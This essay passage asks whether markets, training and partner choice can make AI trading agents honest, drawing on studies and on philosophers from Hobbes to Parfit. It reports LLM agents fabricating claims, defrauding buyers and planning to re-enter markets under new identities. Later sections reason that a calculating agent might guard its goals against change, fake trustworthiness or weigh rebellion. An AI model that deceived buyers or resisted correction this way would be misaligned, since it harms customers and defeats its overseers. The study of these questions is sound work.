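The same technique can reward better conduct. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards that stood for moral principles. In their version of the game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets nothing. A utilitarian reward counts what both players earn together, so cooperating earns the model a higher reward whatever its partner does. If the partner cooperates, the total is 6 when the model cooperates and 4 when it defects. If the partner defects, the totals are 4 and 2.

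Moral training made a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the moral strategies it learned carried over to other games of the same general type. This resembles the character change that defenders of commerce hoped for, because the model acts differently even in games where it isn't rewarded for cooperating. But *MoralReason* (2025), a later study, questions how far the result generalises, since the training and test games were so similar. A model may learn to pick the cooperative option in a small table of payoffs and still falsely claim that a watch case is made of silicone.

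Bad conduct can also spread beyond the tasks an agent was trained on. After their Old Bailey training, Wei and colleagues' models fabricated more when they tried to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to eat better. El and Zou cite a more striking finding by Jan Betley and colleagues. Models fine-tuned on narrow sets of unsafe examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, gave harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. A developer who trains an agent only to sell watch cases therefore can't assume that the training will affect only how it sells.

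Tennant and colleagues designed their rewards to produce a moral agent. Markets reward sales, so someone would have to add a moral incentive. Wei and colleagues tried this by subtracting points whenever the prosecutor used one of eleven improper tactics, such as fabrication, coercion or threats. Improper tactics fell by more than half. Persuasiveness still rose, but only by about a quarter, compared with three-quarters or more when only persuasion was rewarded. A firm that penalises its own agents for such tactics may lose sales to one that doesn't.

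Easier remedies worked less well. Instructions that listed the forbidden tactics helped at first, but the models soon reverted to them, sometimes after noting in their reasoning that the tactics were forbidden. The researchers also trained models to recognise fabricated claims with near-perfect accuracy, but these models used improper tactics about as often as before. The ability to recognise a false claim evidently doesn't stop a model from making it if training rewards the claim.

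*Agent Bazaar* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to keep prices stable as a seller and to spot fraud as a buyer. The trained model outscored every leading model in the study on an index that combined market stability, integrity, welfare and profit. Even untrained competitors did better when the trained seller was present. However, the researchers chose these aims, and a single firm would have little reason to pay for stability that its rivals enjoy for free.

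### Do the best sellers lie more?

Selection can work only if models differ, and Affonso found that they differ widely, at least in how readily they cooperate. It is harder to say whether the market would favour the more honest models.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports on simulated businesses whose agents emailed each other. Of 2,583 emails, 12.6 per cent were misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims of fact. A model's capability rank did not predict how often it misled others or how often others misled it. On this evidence, buyers who pick the most capable model would not make the market more or less honest.

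Firms may instead pick whichever model earns the most. Wei and colleagues cite a July 2026 test by the company Andon Labs, in which Claude Opus 5 ran a simulated vending business and used improper tactics to get better prices from suppliers. Andon Labs called the model "once again the best capitalist, once again misaligned" in its title. This is one model in one simulation, but selecting models for profit would spread this combination of commercial success and misconduct.

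Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five untrained models bargain, each only with a copy of itself. The models earned almost the same amounts but received different ratings for honesty. Whatever a model won as a seller it lost as a buyer, so its average had to come out near half of the gains. The similar earnings are therefore not evidence that honesty makes no difference to profit. To learn which model a market would select, one would have to let the models bargain with each other.

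In the same study, misleading the other side didn't benefit these untrained models. When only the seller knew both sides' limits, it usually misled the buyer about its own limit, but the buyer still took between 58 and 70 per cent of the gains. The uninformed buyers opened with tough offers, while the informed sellers conceded too much. Training can make a model bargain harder, as it did with Qwen3-8B, and dishonesty might then become more profitable.

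*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes earlier findings that moral training can encourage cooperation but also leave models open to exploitation by selfish agents. An honest agent that keeps cooperating with cheats will lose money, and its owner will probably replace it. It would do much better if it could refuse to deal with them.

### Choosing whom to deal with

Biologists and psychologists call this partner choice. The psychologists Nicolas Baumard and Dan Sperber and the biologist Jean-Baptiste André use it to explain how human fairness evolved. According to *Free to choose*, older theories stressed controlling a partner, for instance by answering each defection with another. Under partner choice, a person with a bad partner can find a new one. People who take too much lose their partners, and people who accept too little waste effort on bad ones, so over many generations fair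 people do best. Unlike Henrich's theory, in which whole societies compete through their norms, this one requires only that individuals be free to leave.

*Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016) argues that the mere possibility of choosing partners stabilises many exchanges in nature that would otherwise be open to cheating. People also seem to choose partners as the theory requires. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* (Raihani and Barclay, 2016), people choosing between a rich but stingy partner and a poor but fair one tended to prefer the fair one, especially if wealth could change.

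Partner choice would favour honest AI agents if buyers could detect fraud, compare sellers and leave. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), copies of GPT-4o acting as sellers earned $4 on an honest sale of a good product and $6 by passing off a bad one as good. With these payoffs, the effect could be strong. Suppose that after each purchase, one customer in ten leaves for reasons unrelated to fraud. An honest seller then makes an average of ten sales per customer and earns $40. If customers also notice half of all frauds and leave, a seller that always cheats makes fewer than two sales per customer and earns about $11. Cheating earns more only if customers notice fewer than about one fraud in eighteen.

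Detection is often harder than this suggests. Some customers, like those whom Erlei and Meub's experts overcharged, cannot recognise fraud even afterwards. In other cases, a platform may have only complaints as evidence. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had AI merchants write product listings in competition with rivals. Even when instructed to be honest, the merchants had fabrication rates of 63 to 80 per cent. The researchers then lowered a merchant's rating when complaints rose above the level that honest sellers also receive, and prompted it to reconsider its conduct whenever its rating fell. Fabrication dropped sharply, but merchants whose ratings stayed high regardless went on fabricating. These agents' weights were fixed, so they were responding to deterrence, whereas under selection the same penalty would also drive the worst liars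 out of the market.

To compare sellers, buyers must look at more than the price, and Erlei and Meub's customers mostly didn't. The uninformed agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' negotiations also tended to believe what they heard. If AI buyers are gullible, selection among sellers will favour the better liars until somebody trains or selects the buyers too.

Customers who leave punish a cheat only if the cheat can't easily replace them. A seller that can reopen under another name and has plenty of strangers to sell to can keep cheating, earning $6 a sale instead of $4. *Agent Bazaar* simulates this problem with a single fraudster who floods the market with listings under many identities. When Lei and colleagues asked their sellers about their plans, all the sellers intended to exploit the end of the game, and about 63 per cent of responses showed an intention to return under a new identity.

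Lei and colleagues found that a guarantee worked better than ratings alone. A seller could stake $8 on its claim that a product was good, and would lose the money if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. A successful challenge therefore turned the $6 profit from fraud into a $2 loss. False sales fell from about 46 per market to 14, while total sales and sellers' profits both rose. A fraudster who returned under a new name would still have to stake $8 each time.

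Both sides must also be free to leave. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* presents a model in which the shares people settle on depend on what each could get elsewhere. Partner choice would therefore protect a customer with twenty shops to choose from much better than one who has to use the only seller in town. It would not have protected the captives on Celebes.

Even where buyers can detect fraud, compare alternatives and leave, it's uncertain whether partner choice produces fair-minded agents or careful calculators. Baumard and colleagues think that in humans it produced a real preference for fairness. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* disputes this, because a truly fair person would often give away more than a good reputation requires. If a community thinks a low-born hunter deserves only a third of the catch, a partner who gives him half gains no extra credit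 for it. Someone who calculated how to maintain a good reputation could give away less, at least if they rarely misjudged what others can see, and an AI agent might be better at this calculation than any hunter.

Thousands of shops may run copies of the same model. If a customer catches one copy cheating, that is evidence about all of them, so a model that cheats only when it expects to get away with it would have to judge that correctly in every shop. This discourages cheating only if customers know which model they are dealing with. The shop chooses the model, and if its agent lies well, the shop has no reason to tell customers which model it uses.

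## Could a calculating agent have reason to become trustworthy?

Developers and markets change AI agents from outside, by retraining them or replacing them with rivals. A calculating agent might also choose to change itself, or ask its owner to change it, if being trustworthy would serve its aims better than staying ready to cheat. It would need only a good enough argument, not habit or affection. Philosophers have looked for such an argument since at least the seventeenth century, usually with selfish people in mind.

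### The Foole and the knave

In "Of Other Laws of Nature," a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes raises the problem through a character he calls the Foole. The Foole accepts that people make agreements and that breaking them is called unjust, but he asks why a man shouldn't break one when he gains by it. He asks this especially about cases where the man gains so much that he no longer needs to fear anyone, as when a rebel wins a kingdom.

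Hobbes's main reply is that a man who breaks his word can't rely on having allies. In a state of war nobody is strong enough to survive alone, so everyone needs them. By breaking his word, he declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so, and no group will knowingly take him in. If a group does accept him, he survives by "the errors of other men", which he can't reasonably count on.

This argument works against a man who cheats openly, but not against one who cheats in secret, because he never declares what he is doing. A cheat can also rely on other people's errors more than Hobbes suggests. If he knows that he gets caught one time in a hundred, he can plan for it, as an insurer plans for fires.

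Hobbes separated deterrence from character, and did not suppose that his reply would make anyone just. In the same chapter he says that a man who keeps his word out of fear acts guiltlessly but remains unjust, because he seeks only his own benefit. A just man scorns to owe his comfort to fraud, and Hobbes thought this "gallantness of courage" was rare.

In the conclusion of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume described a more careful cheat. His "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is generally the best policy. He "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions", cheating when it will add to his fortune without doing society much damage.

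Hume admitted that it would be hard to convince anyone who thinks this reasoning needs an answer. He could say that honest people enjoy peace of mind, and that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation eventually meet a temptation that overcomes their caution and permanently lose their reputation. Hume thought that even a knave who is never caught has given up his good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

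These arguments wouldn't persuade a calculating agent without a conscience. Honesty brings peace of mind only to someone who would be troubled by cheating. The knave comes to ruin because he is too weak to keep to a sound plan, but an agent that calculates consistently would keep to it. Whether the gains from cheating are trivial depends on what the agent wants.

Hume also imagined a man with "full power of modelling his own disposition", who must decide which desire to build his happiness on. Hume expected him to choose benevolence, which is pleasant to feel and to remember, and which wins other people's good will, while greed and ambition attract their jealousy. He thought people who lack benevolence mostly wish they had it. An AI developer comes much closer to having this power than any of Hume's readers did. But an agent that doesn't seek pleasure has no reason to choose benevolence for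 its pleasures. Of Hume's reasons, only other people's good will would remain, and a convincing imitation of benevolence would win it just as well.

### Gauthier's bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole without relying on conscience. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he asked which kind of agent gains most, instead of which action gains most. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players might get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever gains it the most at the time, so it defects. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates if it expects its partner to cooperate too, and otherwise defects, so it is hard to exploit.

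Mintoff's *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993) sets out the simplest version of the argument, in which everyone can see which kind of maximiser everyone else is. Nobody cooperates with a straightforward maximiser, so it always gets a payoff of 1. A constrained maximiser gets 2 when it meets another of its kind and 1 otherwise. If a third of the others are constrained maximisers, it averages about 1.33. An agent therefore does better by becoming a constrained maximiser, as long as there are any others to meet.

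Gauthier also concluded, as MacIntosh summarises in *Two Gauthiers?*, that it is rational to act on this disposition once an agent has rationally acquired it. If so, the agent, unlike a straightforward maximiser, would cooperate with a partner of the same kind even in the last round. Two such agents could therefore start trading even if both knew when the trade would end.

But two constrained maximisers might not cooperate. Each will do so if it expects the other to, and Mintoff notes that this gives neither of them a reason to expect it. They may end up waiting for each other. Changing the rule to "cooperate with constrained maximisers" doesn't help much, because it makes the definition of a constrained maximiser circular.

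Mintoff describes constrained maximisers as keeping some agreements for their own sakes, which comes close to a change of character. But they do so only with partners who would do the same, and their other aims may be unchanged. In 2013 Gauthier stopped describing the parties as maximisers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* reports that he now held that rational agents seek outcomes in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing. He presented this as a different idea of rational action, with no motive added to self-interest. This avoids some of the trouble, but an agent that already consistently chooses what best serves its aims may see no reason to adopt it.

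### Why a blush can be useful

The economist Robert Frank thought that people's emotions already give them a way to commit themselves. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), he imagined that Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith would like to steal. If Smith stole it, Jones could have him convicted, but would lose $300 in earnings by spending the day in court. If Jones only calculates, he will let the matter drop, and Smith, who knows this, will take the briefcase. But if Smith knows that Jones would be angry enough to go to court anyway, he will leave the briefcase alone, and Jones will lose neither the briefcase nor the day's earnings.

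Guilt makes promises credible, much as anger makes threats credible. People can safely go into business with someone who would feel wretched about cheating them, even if they could never catch him. But they have to be able to tell that he would feel that way. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) gives the example of a blush. Blushing may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage where people need to trust each other.

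Frank's argument reverses the older case for commerce. Rohan wanted princes to calculate because their passions made them unreliable, but Frank thinks some passions make people reliable exactly when calculation would favor cheating. On his view, an agent without passions lacks a useful means of commitment. If commerce weakened guilt along with the desire for revenge, it would undermine something trade depends on.

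An AI agent has nothing like a blush. The computer-drawn partners in de Melo and colleagues' experiments looked joyful or regretful because the researchers had programmed them to. A model can also write that it would feel terrible about cheating, but this is poor evidence, since a model that would cheat without remorse can write the same sentence just as easily.

### How good must recognition be?

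A small example shows how much depends on telling cooperators from exploiters. Suppose an agent is about to enter a market where everyone else cooperates only with agents they believe are cooperators. The payoffs are again 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Suppose two cooperators recognise each other with probability p and get 2 each. Otherwise both defect and get 1. A cooperator then gets 2p + (1 − p) on average, or 1 + p. An exploiter always defects. It gets 3 if it passes as a cooperator, which happens with probability q, and 1 if it doesn't, so it gets 3q + (1 − q) on average, or 1 + 2q. A cooperator therefore does better than an exploiter when p is greater than 2q.

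If p is 0.8 and q is 0.3, a cooperator earns 1.8 and an exploiter 1.6, so a calculating agent has reason to become a cooperator. If exploiters get better at passing as cooperators and q rises to 0.5, an exploiter earns 2.0 and the agent no longer has that reason. When agents can't tell cooperators from exploiters, p and q are equal, and exploiters earn more than cooperators if anybody cooperates.

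Gauthier made a similar calculation for agents who can partly see each other's intentions. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) improves his calculation by allowing for accidents in which only one of two cooperators recognises the other. With the payoffs used here, these accidents don't change the average, because an agent that gets 0 in one of them will get 3 in another.

Franssen's more serious objection is that Gauthier's argument may work only for a single agent entering a population of fixed rule-followers. The example above has the same limitation, since everyone else in the market is a cooperator and stays one. If others are making the same choice, some will choose to exploit, and a cooperator will sometimes mistake them for fellow cooperators. When a share f of the others are cooperators, a cooperator earns 1 + fp − (1 − f)q on average and an exploiter earns 1 +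 2fq. Cooperators earn more only if p is greater than (1 + 1/f)q.

| Share of others who cooperate | Cooperation pays if | With q at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | p > 2q | p must exceed 0.2 |
| Half | p > 3q | p must exceed 0.3 |
| A quarter | p > 5q | p must exceed 0.5 |
| One in ten | p > 11q | impossible |

Trustworthiness is thus easiest to justify where it is already common. If only one agent in ten in a market cooperates, a calculating agent has no reason to do the same, even if exploiters deceive people only a tenth of the time.

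People have some ability to recognise cooperators. In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let participants who knew they would play a prisoner's dilemma talk beforehand, then asked them to predict each other's choices. Their predictions were better than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three more studies of this kind, reanalysed all known replications and confirmed the result.

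But people must do more than beat chance for cooperation to be worthwhile. If they judge cooperators and exploiters equally well, they must be right more than two-thirds of the time among cooperators and more than three-quarters of the time in an evenly mixed group. Frank didn't expect exploiters to disappear, because checking a partner takes effort. When nearly everyone is honest, people stop checking, and exploitation becomes worthwhile again.

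### Seeming trustworthy

An agent in this example would do best if it exploited others but was taken for a cooperator whenever a real cooperator would be. It would then earn 1 + 2p instead of 1 + p. Parfit (2001) makes this objection to Gauthier in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, arguing that it would be better still to appear trustworthy but really be self-interested.

Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" for this. They can't always hide their intentions while negotiating, so on balance they do better by being trustworthy. In effect, he claimed that q is low. That may be true of people who talk face to face for half an hour, but someone would have to measure q for AI agents that exchange text.

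Even if q is low, the agent may not need to remain trustworthy for long. Parfit argues that Gauthier shows, at most, that trustworthiness benefits people while they are negotiating. Once the other party has done its share, someone would gain by ceasing to be trustworthy for just long enough to break their promise. The agent need not have lied, because it intended to keep the promise when it made it.

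People usually can't keep a conscience while making a deal and drop it when it is time to deliver. The owner of an AI agent could come much closer to this by loading different weights, or adding an instruction to the context, after the other side has paid. *Morals by Agreement* gives little help here. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) says that Gauthier didn't explain the mechanism by which agents would constrain their later choices. Retraining is such a mechanism, but it can also undo the constraint. A partner therefore needs evidence of what the agent will be like at delivery as well as at signing.

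Parfit also denies that it must be rational to act on a disposition that was worth acquiring. In his example, two people are stranded on a desert island, and one tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. The victim stays free in the only way possible, by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut. Gauthier's early view implied that it would be rational to keep the coconut and die, and he once accepted this. He later said that people needn't stick to a disposition that they know has failed to make their lives go better. Parfit answered that the disposition might already have saved the victim's life once, but that this would still be a poor reason to die for a coconut.

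Parfit seems right about the coconut, but a trading partner doesn't need to settle the dispute. Both men agree that an agent may have a self-interested reason to make itself trustworthy, and they disagree about whether to call its later honesty rational. If the agent has really changed, it will deliver the goods whichever of them is right. The partner has more reason to worry that the agent has kept a way to change back.

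### Why an agent might guard its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most agents would resist changes to their goals. An agent that loves books, for instance, would resist a change that made it enjoy burning them, because its future self would then destroy what it now wants to protect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued similarly in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them.

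Suppose an agent wants only paperclips and has a chance to acquire a love of fairness. It would judge the change by its present goal, and a love of fairness would sometimes lead it to give up paperclips to treat somebody well. If trading did form character through habit, the agent would therefore count that as a drawback of trade. Ricard's proud merchant became more pliable without having to agree to it first, but this agent might try to prevent the change. It might ask its owner to keep its weights fixed, or send a copy to do the bargaining and delete the copy afterwards.

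Both writers allowed exceptions, though. Some of Omohundro's are rather exotic, such as an agent whose goal is about its own goals, or one that can save resources by forgetting a goal it will never use. He also thought an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even when taking it would leave the agent worse off, and show this desire to an opponent, who would then be afraid to attack. In Bostrom's corresponding case, an agent that misses good deals because nobody trusts it might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it had done so.

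These additions would serve the same purpose as Frank's anger and guilt, except that the agent would have chosen them. They also fit the general argument, because the agent accepts a new goal only if it expects to achieve more of its old ones by doing so. In the recognition example, with p at 0.8 and q at 0.3, the paperclip agent becomes a cooperator because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it does and 1.6 if it doesn't.

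This gives the agent reason to change as little as it can. Its partners may need to know that it will honour signed contracts for the next year, and it can promise that without coming to care about anyone with whom it has no contract. It would be sensible to give the change an expiry date. An agent that can rebuild its own motives can also make its threats credible, so it might become both a more reliable trader and a more frightening blackmailer.

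### Agents that read each other's code

Agents may be able to make binding commitments without acquiring new goals. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program receives the other's text before it moves. Suppose a player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

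If both players submit this program, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program will defect, and the player who switched will get at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium, even though the game is played only once and both players care only about their own score. In the recognition example, this makes p equal to 1 and q equal to 0. The players are still selfish, but they have given up the ability to change their minds at the last moment.

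An exact match is a very strict test, since adding a blank line to one of two otherwise identical programs will make them defect against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the philosopher Peter Danielson's work on programs that can read and run one another. These programs can recognise partners that aren't copies, but they can also get stuck. If two programs each try to predict the other's move and do the opposite, they will probably run forever without making a move. Two constrained maximisers, each waiting to see whether the other cooperates, could have the same trouble. Danielson nevertheless wrote an approximation of Gauthier's strategy that cooperates with itself and defects against programs that always defect.

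Mihaly Barasz and colleagues found a more general solution in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. When two such programs meet, each one's cooperation depends on the other's, but by a result in logic called Löb's theorem, both find the proofs, even if different people wrote the programs in different ways.

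Danielson's other successful program, the "reciprocal cooperator", is less reassuring. It cooperates with its own kind but defects against programs that would cooperate with it whatever it does, so it scores 3 against them where the constrained maximiser scores 2. A calculating agent would therefore have reason to adopt it over the constrained maximiser. Anyone who trusted an agent that did so unconditionally would be worse off than someone who threatened to retaliate.

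Reading a language model is also much harder than reading a ten-line program. It has billions of weights, and nobody can reliably tell from them what it will do in a new situation. Two agents could check that their weights match, but the same weights behave differently under different instructions. A partner would therefore also need to see the agent's context, which may include things the owner wants to keep private, such as the highest price the agent may pay. Someone would also have to guarantee that the agent is running the code it shows.

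It may be easier to put the commitment in a small separate program. A program that holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive can be ten lines long, and both sides can read it. It does the same job as the $8 stake in Lei and colleagues' market, where a seller lost money if a buyer proved its claim false. The buyer can then trade safely without knowing anything about the seller's character, as long as the program can check whether the right goods have arrived.

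### A nation of devils

Immanuel Kant thought that a whole state could work in this way. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he claimed that even a nation of devils could set up a state if they were intelligent. Each devil needs laws to protect him but is secretly inclined to exempt himself. A good constitution would make their selfish inclinations check each other, so that in public they behaved as if they had no bad intentions.

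Kant's devils are sensible knaves who have agreed to be policed. Kant expected something similar between states, because he thought the spirit of commerce could not coexist with war and would sooner or later take hold of every nation. Governments would then promote peace for financial reasons, without needing a moral motive.

Kant's claim covers only public conduct, and he knew that this leaves out a great deal. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. The customers get honest service, but Kant did not conclude that the man acted from duty, since a fixed price is good policy in a busy shop. A constitution for devils gives the shopkeeper no reason to be honest when he is sure nobody can find out.

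The devils also have to staff their own courts. Kant wrote in 1784 that man is an animal who needs a master, and that any master is another animal who needs one too. He thought nobody could build anything entirely straight from such crooked wood. Devils can watch each other, and an inspector rewarded for catching thieves may work hard without loving justice. This arrangement would be less safe if the inspectors and the thieves were copies of the same AI model, since similar models seem to cooperate more easily.

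The devils accept laws only because they need them. Hobbes relied on the same assumption when he said that nobody could hope to defend himself without allies. A devil strong enough to manage alone would have no reason to accept them, and he would be like the man the Foole described, whose gains put him beyond the power of others. Hobbes replied that nobody could reasonably expect a rebellion to succeed, and that a successful rebel would teach others to overthrow him in turn. A calculating agent would treat this reply as an estimate of the odds and check it again whenever its strength increased.
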